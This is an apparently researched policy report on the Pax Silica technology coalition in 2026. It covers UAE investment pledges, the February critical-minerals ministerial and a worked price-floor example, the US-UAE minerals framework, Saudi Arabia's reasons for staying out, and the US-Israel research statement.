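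A better comparison is the UAE's total stock of foreign direct investment in the United States, which had passed $38 billion by 2022, according to the 2023 joint statement. Its similarity to the 2024 trade figure is a coincidence. Direct investment normally means a lasting stake that gives the investor some influence over a business. In an average year, the UAE would have to invest more than three times the total direct investment it had built up by 2022.

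An Abu Dhabi official said in September 2026 that the emirate's sovereign wealth funds held about $1.8 trillion, according to Kim (2026) in *한국서 개발, UAE서 실증*, a Korean-language report for ZDNet Korea. The pledge equals more than three-quarters of that sum. The funds could meet part of it by reinvesting profits or moving money from other countries, and Emirati companies could contribute or borrow, but the pledge would still require an enormous shift of investment towards one economy.

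The total is easier to reach if investment is defined broadly. The foreign ministry's page on economic relations puts existing Emirati "direct investments" in the United States at more than $1 trillion, about 26 times the 2022 figure. The $1 trillion figure probably includes ordinary holdings of shares and bonds. If the pledge counts those too, a fund could contribute to it by buying American shares on the stock exchange, which would do little for the supply of chips or minerals.

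In March 2025, the White House did not explain how the UAE's pledged US investments would add up to $1.4 trillion, Holland and Maccioni reported for Reuters in *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*. Some of the deals announced with the pledge were already public, but a planned investment in an aluminium smelter was new.

By May 2026 the two countries had announced more than $100 billion in investments and deals since Trump's visit to the UAE a year earlier, according to a U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council count reported in The National's *US-UAE investment surged in year since Trump visit, report says* (2026). That total is below the $140 billion average. It may include purchases from American companies as well as investments, and it counts announcements rather than money spent. But a ten-year programme can start slowly, and the UAE reaffirmed the pledge after war with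 Iran broke out.

The two governments were more positive. In June 2026 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a senior Emirati official who also oversees some of the state's investments, reviewed a progress report with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the UAE Embassy, the report showed that the UAE was "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets". This could be consistent with the council's count if the first-year target was well below $140 billion.

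### The promised deal with South Korea

At the signing, Al Hajeri told The National that the UAE would announce an AI investment deal with South Korea "very soon" and that other countries would follow. By mid-September 2026, the UAE and South Korea had held several meetings about AI investment but had apparently not announced a new deal of this kind.

The plan began before Pax Silica. Officials exchanged a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Framework during South Korean President Lee Jae Myung's state visit to Abu Dhabi in November 2025, according to the UAE Presidency's *UAE, Korean Presidents witness exchange of multiple memoranda of understanding* (2025). The Korea Times (2025) reported that South Korea also agreed to take part in Stargate UAE, a data centre project in Abu Dhabi led by American companies. Al Hajeri may have been referring to an investment under the AI framework.

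The closest thing to a commitment came in late February 2026, when Kang Hoonshik, the South Korean president's chief of staff, returned from the UAE and said the two countries would restructure an Emirati pledge to invest $30 billion in South Korea. The money would now go to areas including AI and nuclear power, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kang Hoonshik*. But the UAE had made that pledge in 2023, and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, had originally focused it on climate and energy, according to EnterpriseAM. Kang did not say how much would go to AI and left the details to a memorandum expected from the two presidents' next summit.

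MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, had agreed earlier in February to an early visit to South Korea by an investment delegation. MGX usually invests $500 million to $2 billion per deal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Plans to Build MGX's Sovereign AI Ecosystem*, so even one deal could have fulfilled Al Hajeri's prediction.

In May the UAE sent 25 representatives, including people from MGX and Mubadala, to a forum in Seoul on AI infrastructure and semiconductors. Digital Today reported that South Korean companies presented investment plans to them. Mohammad Alhawi, the Emirati official who led the delegation, spoke of a "decisive step forward", but the only sum he mentioned was the $30 billion from 2023, according to Zawya's *UAE Ministry of Investment leads high-level delegation to the Republic of Korea*.

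Another investment forum followed in Seoul on September 16. Participants signed memoranda on investment and advanced industries. South Korean officials proposed that the two countries develop technology in South Korea, test it in the UAE and sell it worldwide. Kim's report on the forum doesn't give a value for any AI investment. Two days later, Lee met an Emirati official and called for continued cooperation, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee meets UAE official to discuss continued cooperation* (2026).

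## What came of the invitation to the February 4 minerals meeting?

The UAE took part in the Critical Minerals Ministerial in Washington on February 4, 2026. Helberg had invited the minister Saeed Al Hajeri, but Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, the Minister of Investment, went instead and signed a minerals framework with Helberg. The two governments intended to take steps towards financing projects within six months. That deadline passed on August 4, and by early December neither government appears to have named or funded a project under the framework.

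### Who went to Washington

The invitation became public on January 14, when The National mentioned it in its report on the Abu Dhabi signing. On February 4 the UAE's foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, met officials from Guatemala, Burundi and Albania who had come to Dubai for the World Governments Summit. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Abdullah bin Zayed receives officials participating in World Governments Summit* (2026) lists Al Hajeri among those at the meetings. A flight from Dubai to Washington takes about 14 hours, so he could hardly have also attended the minerals meeting that day. Later in February, he and the foreign minister met the US Commerce Secretary in Washington, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Abdullah bin Zayed meets US Secretary of Commerce in Washington*.

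Neither government seems to have explained the substitution. The scheduling clash with the Dubai summit is one likely reason. Another is that the framework is mainly about paying for mines and factories, which is closer to Alsuwaidi's job than to Al Hajeri's. The substitution doesn't look like a snub, since Alsuwaidi runs a ministry while Al Hajeri is one of several ministers of state.

The UAE would probably have been invited even without Helberg's tour. He had invited Qatar two days earlier, and the State Department invited dozens of countries he had not visited.

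### Why AI hardware depends on minerals

An AI data centre contains many materials besides silicon. The motors in its hard disks and cooling fans use rare-earth magnets. Some specialised chips, including ones that control electric power, contain gallium, and copper carries the electricity.

China mines 70 per cent of the world's rare earths and processes 90 per cent of them, Fitzgerald reports in *UAE and US sign critical minerals and rare earths framework*. Processing matters because magnet makers cannot use ore until a refinery has separated the metals in it, and separating rare earths takes many stages because they are chemically so alike.

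Countries other than China mine about 30 per cent of the world's rare earths but process only about 10 per cent. If the figures are comparable, roughly two-thirds of what those countries mine passes through Chinese plants. A new mine in Australia or Africa therefore does little to reduce dependence on China unless someone also builds a refinery elsewhere.

This gives Beijing leverage over factories that have no other supplier. China has used export controls as a political tool before and could reimpose restrictions on rare earths and magnets at any time, according to *Critical Minerals Ministerial Introduces New International Cooperation Strategy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also warned that China might retaliate before other suppliers were ready, in response to the effort to find them.

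### The Critical Minerals Ministerial

The State Department hosted the meeting, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio presided, joined by Vice President JD Vance and several cabinet members. Representatives of 54 countries and the European Commission attended, including 43 ministers, according to a State Department fact sheet republished by allAfrica (2026). The countries included all eight that had signed the Pax Silica Declaration with the United States by mid-January and 46 that had not, so a country did not have to join the coalition to attend.

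Helberg was also due to speak at an industry forum the day before the ministerial, along with John Moolenaar, chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China, according to the programme in CSIS's *Securing Critical Mineral Supply* (2026). After the ministerial, Helberg and Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau brought mining executives together in a task force to advance priority projects.

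Reports differ on how openly the Americans talked about China. Fitzgerald wrote that nobody mentioned it during the forum, but The Jerusalem Post reported that US officials called reliance on Chinese materials a direct threat to national security.

#### FORGE

Rubio used the meeting to launch the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement, or FORGE, a group of countries meant to coordinate their minerals policies and projects. It replaced the Minerals Security Partnership, which dated from 2022. CSIS reported that all 17 members of the older group agreed to FORGE's broader mandate.

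The older partnership mainly tried to bring investors and projects together. FORGE seems likely to focus on trade rules and leave investment to agreements between individual governments, according to *US critical minerals policy goes collaborative with FORGE* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. According to the article, it was still unclear a week after the launch which countries would take part. Signing a minerals agreement with Washington therefore did not in itself give a country a seat in FORGE.

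In July 2026, the State Department announced that the United States was taking over from South Korea as chair of the forum (Prokerala, *US takes over from S. Korea as chair of 'FORGE'*, 2026). A month earlier, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include the UAE, had agreed to align their minerals stockpiling and set up a platform to monitor supplies, according to *G7 Acts on Critical Minerals as China Tightens Grip* (Francis, 2026). They also set a 2030 target of capping rare-earth supply at 60 per cent, presumably from any one country.

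#### The bilateral agreements

The State Department counted eleven new bilateral frameworks and memorandums of understanding on the day. Its fact sheet names ten of the partners:

- Argentina, Ecuador, Paraguay and Peru;
- Guinea and Morocco;
- the Cook Islands and the Philippines;
- the UAE and Uzbekistan.

The eleventh was apparently the United Kingdom, which the Atlantic Council includes in its count of 11. CSIS counted 13, perhaps because it included arrangements such as a separate action plan with Mexico.

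The UAE's framework was one of many minerals agreements. Washington had signed ten others in the previous five months and finished negotiating 17 more. The Atlantic Council called the pace impressive but added that "framework agreements are not operational mines".

### How a price floor would work

Vance proposed a trade zone in which members would set a reference price for each mineral at each stage of production. Adjustable tariffs would keep imports from selling below that price. The zone was meant to counter the dumping that drives private investors away from new mines and refineries.

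Suppose a new refinery spends $80 to produce a kilogram of metal, including repayments on its construction loans. The world price is $100 when the refinery opens. A competitor whose government covers its losses then cuts its price to $60. The zone's members respond with a price floor of $85.

| Situation | Competitor's price | Tariff | Price inside the zone | Refinery's result per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
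| Refinery opens | $100 | None | $100 | $20 profit |
| Competitor cuts its price; no floor | $60 | None | $60 | $20 loss |
| Same price; floor of $85 | $60 | $25 | $85 | $5 profit |
| Competitor cuts again; floor of $85 | $50 | $35 | $85 | $5 profit |

The last row shows why the tariff has to be adjustable. If it were fixed at $25, the competitor could sell at $50 and buyers in the zone would pay $75, which is below the refinery's costs. When the tariff is adjustable, a further price cut only raises it. A lender who knows this in advance has less reason to fear a price war, and so more reason to finance the refinery.

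CSIS lists several closures that followed periods of low prices, including nickel operations in New Caledonia and Australia and a cobalt mine in the United States. In the week of its analysis, the American company Albemarle announced it would shut down a lithium processing plant in Western Australia.

But the protection raises manufacturers' costs. In the example, a magnet manufacturer inside the zone pays $85 a kilogram for metal it could otherwise buy for $60. If it needs 100,000 kilograms a year, it pays an extra $2.5 million, which it will try to pass on to its customers. CSIS expected the effect on any single product to be small but thought the total across the economy could matter to households. Companies that build AI hardware would be among the buyers.

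A floor doesn't make an inefficient refinery competitive either. With the floor at $85 per kilogram, a refinery that spends $95 would still lose $10 on every kilogram. Nor can a floor help a refinery sell outside the zone, where the competitor's price still applies. Washington needs partners because an American floor by itself would protect a very small market. The United States accounts for only 1.7 per cent of the world's rare earth consumption and 3.6 per cent of its cobalt consumption, according to CSIS.

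The United States had previously guaranteed prices for individual companies, notably MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer. The Atlantic Council saw the new plan as a way to spread the burden beyond American taxpayers. But Vance's February proposal left the main details open, including when the price floors would start and how members would enforce them. Setting the floors would also be difficult because prices vary by mineral, stage of production and country. When the United States took over FORGE in July, the State Department's statement, as quoted by Prokerala, contained a promise to speed up mineral projects but did not mention price floors.

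### What the US-UAE framework contains

Alsuwaidi and Helberg signed the framework on the sidelines of the ministerial, and the UAE announced it two days later. The main public account, the UAE Embassy's *UAE and United States Sign Framework to Strengthen Secure Supply* (2026), summarises the provisions but does not reproduce the text.

The Government of Lithuania's *Framework between the Government of the United States of America* is an American template with almost the same title, with "Country X" in place of the partner's name. It closely follows the order and wording of the embassy's summary, so Washington very probably offered the UAE a version of this text. The two sides may have changed some clauses, so the template does not prove what Alsuwaidi signed.

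#### Stockpiling

The two countries plan to use existing tools to speed up supply, including American stockpiles and the UAE's strategic reserves. A stockpile gives manufacturers time to find another supplier if a government cuts off exports. It can also help a new mine by adding a buyer for its output.

Washington was expanding its own reserves. On February 2, Trump announced Project Vault, a minerals reserve for American manufacturers, with a loan of up to $10 billion from the Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), a government lender. The embassy doesn't say which minerals the UAE holds in reserve or whether either country could draw on the other's supplies.

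#### Choosing and financing projects

The governments intend to look for gaps in the supply chain and choose priority projects together. They can then support a project with loans, guarantees or insurance, or by buying a share of the business. They can also arrange offtake agreements, in which a customer promises, before a plant opens, to buy its output. This makes it easier for the plant's owner to borrow.

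Within six months, by August 4, 2026, the two sides intended to "take steps to provide financing" to projects in each country, whose products would go to buyers in both. At the January dialogue in Abu Dhabi, by contrast, officials had discussed minerals investments in third countries. The UAE is not a major producer of critical minerals, so a project there would more likely be a refinery or recycling plant than a mine.

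The target is worded so weakly that a government could plausibly claim to have taken "steps" after holding talks with a bank. The model is slightly more ambitious, as it refers to "significant amounts in financing", but it makes all activities subject to the availability of funds. It states that the framework creates no legally binding obligations, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice.

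#### Prices, permits and sales

The governments also plan to speed up permits, map mineral deposits, invest in recycling and review sales of mineral assets for security risks. Such a review could help a government stop a Chinese company from buying a mine or refinery.

On prices, the embassy mentions only "high-standard market mechanisms" and cooperation on global pricing problems, while the model explicitly calls for marketplaces protected by price floors. The UAE may have negotiated softer wording, or the embassy may have summarised the clause loosely. Either way, the framework did not create a price floor.

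The model also has a "first look" clause, under which each government expects to give the other advance notice of minerals assets that may be up for sale. That could be valuable to American investors looking for alternatives to Chinese suppliers, but the embassy left it out of its summary.

SAFE, an American energy-security group, wrote its *Summary of Bilateral Critical Minerals Deals* (2026) before the texts of the February agreements were available. It expected non-binding memorandums like those Malaysia and Thailand had signed in October 2025, with no named projects or investment commitments. SAFE may have been wrong about the type of document in the UAE's case, but its expectations about projects and investment have held up better.

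### Did the six-month target produce anything?

The official account of the June investment review, the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026), doesn't mention the minerals framework. Its closest thing to a minerals project is an aluminium smelter that Emirates Global Aluminium plans to build in Oklahoma. The company was planning the smelter in 2025, before the framework, and was still "advancing plans" in June 2026. Officials could still present it as the kind of project they had in mind, because aluminium is on the US government's list of critical minerals.

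Washington announced new minerals funding just after the deadline. On August 7 EXIM announced three rare-earth deals worth $58 million in total, according to its *Trump Administration Announces $58M in Major New Critical Mineral Deals* (2026). Two days later, Gulf Times published a Reuters report, *US to invest $3bn in critical minerals projects to bolster national security* (2026), on a much larger programme for minerals and batteries. The timing suggests a possible link, but both announcements focused on strengthening American supply, and neither appears to have involved the UAE.

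An older arrangement offered the UAE a more tangible benefit, a share of 50,000 tons of copper. The February fact sheet refers to the US International Development Finance Corporation's negotiations over a joint venture with an African trading company, which had secured 100,000 tons for the United States and another 50,000 for American allies, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It doesn't specify the UAE's share. The fact sheet lists the arrangement among the support Washington had already given, so it can't have resulted from the framework signed that day.

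The UAE and the United States may have made progress without publicly naming a project. Governments often negotiate financing in private, and six months is very short for a refinery. The war with Iran may also have delayed decisions. But the comparable October 2025 agreement with Australia was much more specific from the start. Each government agreed to invest at least $1 billion within six months, and the plans included $200 million for a gallium plant in Western Australia, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *US and Australia sign landmark Critical Minerals Framework*. SAFE lists eight identified projects under that agreement. The UAE and the United States announced neither a sum nor a project, which made it harder to hold them to the deadline.

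### Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Israel

The other three countries on Helberg's tour also attended the ministerial, but none of them signed a minerals agreement with the United States that day.

| Country | Representative on February 4 | Signed a minerals agreement there? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, Minister of Investment | Yes |
| Qatar | Ahmed Al Sayed, Minister of State for Foreign Trade Affairs | No |
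| Saudi Arabia | Bandar Alkhorayef, Minister of Industry and Mineral Resources | No |
| Israel | Gideon Sa'ar, Foreign Minister | No |

Al Sayed, who had signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Doha, also attended the industry forum on February 3, according to The Peninsula's *Minister of State for Foreign Trade attends Ministerial Meeting on Critical Minerals* (2026). So Qatar accepted the invitation Helberg had made at that signing, but it didn't get its own minerals agreement until November.

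Sa'ar called the meeting an important strategic move by the Trump administration. He told The Jerusalem Post that the American-led coalition was designed to "guarantee its members the supply of critical minerals". This was still a hope, since the plans for FORGE and the price floors did not yet guarantee anyone deliveries.

The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported Alkhorayef's attendance without mentioning a new agreement. Saudi Arabia had less need of one. CSIS's *What's in the New U.S.-Saudi Minerals Agreement?* reports that the country had already concluded a minerals framework with Washington in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit. SAFE links that framework to a planned rare-earth refinery in Saudi Arabia backed by the Pentagon, MP Materials and the Saudi mining company Maaden. The UAE, unlike Saudi Arabia, had joined Pax Silica, but it did not yet have a named minerals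 project.

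## Why did Saudi Arabia not join during the tour?

Saudi Arabia was probably not close to signing the Pax Silica Declaration in January 2026. Helberg held a first round of talks in Riyadh that week and said afterwards that discussions about membership were in the "early stages". Neither government seems to have explained publicly why Saudi Arabia stayed out, and the kingdom still had not signed by early December. Saudi Arabia already had its own agreements with Washington on AI, chips and minerals, so it had less need to hurry than a country without them.

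### The stop in Riyadh

There is little public information about the Saudi stop. On Tuesday, January 13, the day after the Doha signing, Helberg met Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi Minister of Communications and Information Technology, in Riyadh. They discussed expanding the two countries' partnership in AI and advanced technology, developing Saudi talent and supporting entrepreneurs, according to Saudi Gazette's *Alswaha, senior US official discuss expanding AI partnership* (2026). The short report doesn't mention Pax Silica or any signed document. No other Saudi meeting appears to be on record.

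The Future Minerals Forum, the Saudi government's annual conference on minerals and their supply chains, opened in Riyadh the same day and ran until January 15. Its ministerial roundtable drew 100 governments and 59 "multilaterals", presumably international organisations, according to the Saudi Ministry of Industry and Mineral Resources' *5th Ministerial Roundtable Concludes with 100 Governments and 59 Multilaterals* (2026). Bandar Alkhorayef, the minister who attended the Washington minerals meeting three weeks later, opened the roundtable. He said minerals were becoming a shared global priority as governments sought resilient supply chains for growth, energy and digital infrastructure, Arab News' *Saudi minister casts minerals as global priority as FMF draws 100+ countries* (2026) reports.

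This was close to Helberg's own message, and the forum would have been a natural place for him to deliver it, but there seems to be no public record that he attended. He also had little time, since he was in Doha on January 12 and in Abu Dhabi on January 14. Audrey Robertson, an Assistant Secretary of Energy, did attend. She told the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah that the United States was looking for partnerships in high-quality Saudi mining projects, according to Arab News' *US seeks mining partnerships with Saudi Arabia, energy official says* (2026).

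Helberg's remark about the "early stages" comes from The National's report on the Abu Dhabi signing. Varghese's *Major move*, a Gulf News article on the same event, adds that Helberg described that week's talks as a first round and pointed out that Riyadh already had a major AI deal with Washington. Helberg didn't say whether an invitation to join the coalition would follow.

So there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia turned down an invitation in January. It may not have received one.

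### What Saudi Arabia already had

The AI deals began with President Trump's visit to Riyadh in May 2025. Saudi Arabia used the visit to present Humain, a new AI company backed by its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists agreements with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD and the cloud computing provider Amazon Web Services (AWS).

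Progress was then slower than either side had expected. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, reports that observers blamed complications including China's role in the region and resistance within the US bureaucracy. The deals regained momentum when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November. He won final approval to import tens of thousands of advanced American chips that Washington had promised earlier in the year, according to the Middle East Institute.

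The chips were part of a much larger bargain. The crown prince committed to invest $1 trillion in the American economy, AGSI reports, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) mentions a US sale of F-35 fighter jets to Saudi Arabia. The two governments also concluded the minerals framework that later supported plans for a Saudi rare-earth refinery. At a US-Saudi investment forum, Humain and Elon Musk's xAI announced a large data centre, and AWS announced another, according to AllMind AI's *Why the world’s richest man and the CEO of the most valuable*, a summary of press coverage.

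| Date | Agreement or decision | Type |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Humain to buy at least 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Company purchase, dependent on US export approval |
| May 2025 | $10 billion infrastructure partnership with AMD | Company agreement |
| May 2025 | $5 billion AWS zone for AI in Saudi Arabia | Company commitment |
| November 2025 | Imports of tens of thousands of advanced chips | US government approval |
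| November 2025 | Critical minerals framework | Agreement between governments |
| November 2025 | 500-megawatt data centre for xAI | Company plan |
| November 2025 | 100-megawatt AWS data centre in Riyadh | Company plan |

The export approval matters most to the question of membership because joining the coalition doesn't grant one. Saudi Arabia had obtained its approval less than a month before the coalition existed. The wait from May to November also shows how much influence Washington already had over Riyadh through export licensing, even without a declaration.

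The other items are less certain. An announced data centre may open late or at a smaller size, and the xAI project would have only a tenth of the capacity planned for the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. Humain was still expanding a year later. In November 2026 its chief executive set out plans to roll out an "AI stack", the layers of technology needed to run AI, in December and to launch HUMAIN+ in 2027 (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*).

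### Possible reasons for waiting

No Saudi official appears to have given a reason, so every explanation involves some guesswork. Timing is the explanation with the most direct evidence, at least for January. The other explanations may matter more for the following months.

#### Timing

Washington did not expect a Saudi signature on this trip. Business Recorder's *Qatar, UAE to join US-led effort to bolster technology supply chain* (2026), which carries Helberg's January 11 Reuters interview, gives signing dates only for Qatar and the UAE and mentions Saudi Arabia as the host of the minerals forum. Helberg's comments in Abu Dhabi fit this, because a first round of talks rarely ends with a signature.

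Governments could join quickly without having attended the December summit. Saudi Arabia was not there, though the UAE was, but Qatar was also absent and signed a month later. Lack of time also cannot explain why Saudi Arabia stayed out later in 2026, when 16 others joined. The coalition grew from nine signatories when Helberg left Abu Dhabi to 25 by August, by ITIF's count.

#### Little added benefit

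Saudi Arabia may have seen little use in a statement of principles because it already had chips, data centre projects and a minerals framework. Helberg hinted at this explanation by pointing to the existing AI deal. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but acknowledges that critics have called it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

The UAE's decision to sign weakens this argument, because it also had an AI partnership with Washington. RUSI reports that G42, the UAE's leading AI company, had struck deals to import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, far more than Humain's initial order. Al Hajeri still valued the recognition as a trusted partner, and signing a non-binding text commits a country to little. The lack of extra benefit therefore better explains why Riyadh was in no hurry to sign than why it would refuse.

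#### Ties with China

Tobias Feakin, who wrote the RUSI commentary, observed in 2025 that many Gulf capitals still preferred "balancing, not choosing" between Washington and Beijing. He was describing the region in general, months before Pax Silica began. Huawei and other Chinese companies had invested heavily in the Gulf's cloud services and smart-city projects, so joining a coalition meant to reduce dependence on China could be awkward for Riyadh.

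Saudi Arabia has been similarly cautious about a group that includes China. The Carnegie Endowment reported in November 2024 that Riyadh had neither accepted nor rejected an invitation to join BRICS, a bloc of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. When South Africa's foreign minister said the Saudis had confirmed their membership, an official Saudi source publicly denied it. At the bloc's October 2024 summit in Russia, the Saudi foreign minister promised only a stronger partnership. Saudi Arabia seems to have a habit of taking part in such groups without formally joining, and this could extend to American groups.

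Concern about China is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The declaration doesn't name China, and India, a founding member of BRICS, signed it in February 2026. Fahad Badar's *Pax Silica connects the world* argues that Qatar and the UAE joined without alienating Beijing. Saudi Arabia could probably have signed in January without much damage to its relations with China.

That may have changed in August, when the draft State Department letter described membership as a commitment and ruled out joining conflicting initiatives. A government that wanted to work with both powers now had a better reason to wait. *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (Martin, 2026), a September article on Humain's chief executive and the Saudi AI strategy, suggests neutrality in its title, but a slogan in a headline is poor evidence of government policy.

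#### Reluctance to share a framework with Israel

Saudi Arabia has no diplomatic relations with Israel. BTI, a German index of political and economic change, reports that the two countries seemed close to normalisation before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Israel's military response then made a deal politically damaging for Riyadh because of widespread public sympathy for the Palestinians. BTI's assessment ends in January 2025 and does not cover Pax Silica, so it is conjecture that the same concern kept Saudi Arabia from joining the coalition during the tour.

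Qatar, like Saudi Arabia, has no diplomatic relations with Israel, but that did not prevent it from signing the Pax Silica declaration when Israel was already a member.

Saudi Arabia's own record also counts against a simple version of the explanation:

- It signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for space exploration, in July 2022, six months after Israel, according to NASA's *List of the Signatories by Date* (2024).
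- Its minerals minister and Israel's foreign minister both attended the Washington minerals meeting on February 4, 2026.
- Both countries were members of Trump's Board of Peace at its first meeting on February 19, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs' *List of participants in the inaugural Board of Peace meeting*.

The Artemis example predates the war in Gaza, so it shows only what was acceptable in 2022. The other two are better evidence because they come from the weeks just after Helberg's visit. However, the Board of Peace grew out of Trump's plan for Gaza, so Riyadh could present its membership as help for the Palestinians, which it could not do with a technology coalition.

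A narrower version of the explanation is still plausible. Helberg said that bringing Israel and Qatar into one framework "effectively fast-tracks diplomatic normalisation", The National reported. Saudi recognition would matter much more to Israel than Qatari recognition, and a Saudi signature would have drawn far more talk of normalisation. Riyadh may have been willing to join a group that included Israel but not to let an American official describe the signing as a step towards recognition. No public statement from either government confirms this.

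### Saudi Arabia's position by December 2026

Saudi Arabia was still missing from public lists of the declaration's signatories in late 2026. It apparently didn't sign the main related statements either.

Signing the AI Opportunity Statement would have been easier for Saudi Arabia than joining the coalition, since Bahrain signed it in June without joining. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) gives the number of signatories as 35 but doesn't name them all. Middle East AI News, which covers the region closely, identified Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE as signatories but not Saudi Arabia. It would probably have mentioned Saudi Arabia, the largest economy in the Gulf, if the country had signed, but the omission isn't proof.

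The evidence is clearer for the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, a text on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Saudi Arabia's absence reveals little by itself, because all ten had already joined Pax Silica and most of the coalition's other members did not sign either.

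Saudi Arabia continued to develop its relations with Washington outside the coalition. On July 22 the two governments signed an agreement on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, according to a Saudi energy ministry announcement reported in Arab News' *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026). Saudi Arabia was also expanding its critical minerals partnerships around the world. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Unlocking the Shield* (2026) describes the country's own deposits in the Arabian Shield, along its western coast. Together with its energy and capital, these deposits would make Saudi Arabia a strong candidate for Helberg's "coalition of capabilities", and they also help it bargain alone.

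One Saudi columnist has a more ambitious role in mind for the country than membership of an American group. Bin Saud (2026), in *Riyadh pioneering the OPEC+ of AI*, an opinion piece in Arab News from December 6, likens Saudi Arabia's part in AI to its position in OPEC+, the alliance of oil exporters in which it is a leading member. The Saudi government itself doesn't appear to have ruled out joining Pax Silica. Neither side has said publicly whether the talks that Helberg began in January got beyond their early stages.

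## What did Israel, already a member, get from the visit?

Israel, which had signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, got a joint statement with the United States on AI and technology research. Helberg and Erez Askal, the head of Israel's National AI Directorate, signed it in Jerusalem on January 16, 2026. The statement is non-binding and commits neither government to spend money. Ten days after the signing, an Israeli newspaper reported a much larger plan for an American-run technology park in southern Israel. Neither government appears to have publicly confirmed that plan by early December 2026.

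### The ceremony at the City of David

Askal and Helberg signed at the ceremony, which Gideon Sa'ar, Israel's foreign minister, and Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador, also attended, according to Alhurra's *Israel, U.S. Unveil Strategic Partnership in Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies*. Sa'ar called the partnership "another milestone in our unbreakable alliance". Askal said work would start immediately and include joint laboratories in Israel, where researchers and companies from both countries could test AI systems using shared data, according to JNS's *US, Israel launch strategic partnership on AI in Jerusalem* (2026). He also planned similar agreements with other countries over the following year.

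The City of David is an archaeological park just south of Jerusalem's Old City, on what many archaeologists consider the oldest part of Jerusalem. It lies in Silwan, a mostly Palestinian neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. Israel captured East Jerusalem in the 1967 war and later annexed it, but most countries regard it as occupied territory, and Palestinians want it as the capital of a future state. Elad, the organisation that runs the park, also settles Jewish families in Silwan. Critics therefore see the park as a way to strengthen Israel's hold on the neighbourhood, while supporters see it as a place where visitors can explore Jewish history.

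The United States recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital in 2017 but left the city's final boundaries to negotiation. An official American ceremony in Silwan could easily look like support for Israel's claim to that part of the city. Holding it there was also awkward for a coalition that had admitted two Arab states the same week.

Helberg presented the site as a symbol of resilience. In his speech, *Signing of the U.S.-Israel Joint Statement (Pax Silica Framework)*, he said that ruins usually recalled what people had lost, but that these were "a reminder of what refuses to die". He said this was the right place to sign because the stones had seen both destruction and return. He didn't mention the Palestinian residents or the dispute over the area.

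### What the joint statement contains

The US and Israeli governments' *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026) is about a page long. It calls the partnership a "cornerstone" of Pax Silica and lists these fields of cooperation:

- **AI:** joint work on machine learning for healthcare, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, with training programmes and shared research platforms;
- **semiconductors:** an expansion of existing research projects that involve companies from both countries;
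- **space:** continued cooperation on space science and through the Artemis Accords;
- **robotics:** a new bilateral programme to speed up automation;
- **materials:** research into materials for high-tech products;
- **energy:** research into battery storage, electricity grids and other advanced systems;
- **research security:** closer cooperation to protect sensitive technologies.

Most of this is research, and some of it was already under way. Helberg told the audience that the statement "tasks us to move beyond admiration—and into production", but it doesn't include a factory or a production target. Askal's laboratories could fit under the "joint platforms for basic and applied research", though the statement doesn't mention laboratories. Huckabee said the cooperation also covered supply chains, critical minerals and quantum computing, Alhurra reported, but the statement doesn't name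 any of the three.

The last item on the official list is the integration of Israel's research and technology sector as a secure "Pax Silica node". The phrase suggests that Israeli laboratories and companies would work closely with those of other members. The statement doesn't define the term or specify which companies would belong to the node, what security rules they would follow or whether it would have a physical location. A node could therefore be anything from a label for existing cooperation to a fenced campus.

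The Joint Economic Development Group, an existing forum for American and Israeli economic officials, is to serve as the main steering committee. This gives the partnership somewhat more structure than the Pax Silica Declaration, which has no supervising body. But the statement sets no budget or deadlines for the committee, whose only task is to give "strategic direction".

Under its closing clauses, the statement is "an expression of intent" and creates no binding rights or obligations under domestic or international law. It doesn't commit either side "to the expenditure of funds". Any part of the plan that required a change in the law would have to wait for the normal domestic procedures.

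#### Status, but no new right to chips

Alhurra and the Israeli business newspaper Globes described Israel as the first country to sign a bilateral agreement of this kind under Pax Silica. Whether it was first depends on whether the statement that Japan and the United States signed on the eve of the December summit counts. Israel's was the only such agreement Helberg concluded on this tour, and he called the country an "anchor partner".

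That status could be useful. Tal Pavel, an Israeli technology expert, noted in an Alhurra interview that the Biden administration's now-rescinded AI Diffusion Rule had put Israel in a middle category with dozens of other countries, whose companies would have had limited access to some advanced chips. Israel therefore has reason to secure a better position before Washington changes its policy again.

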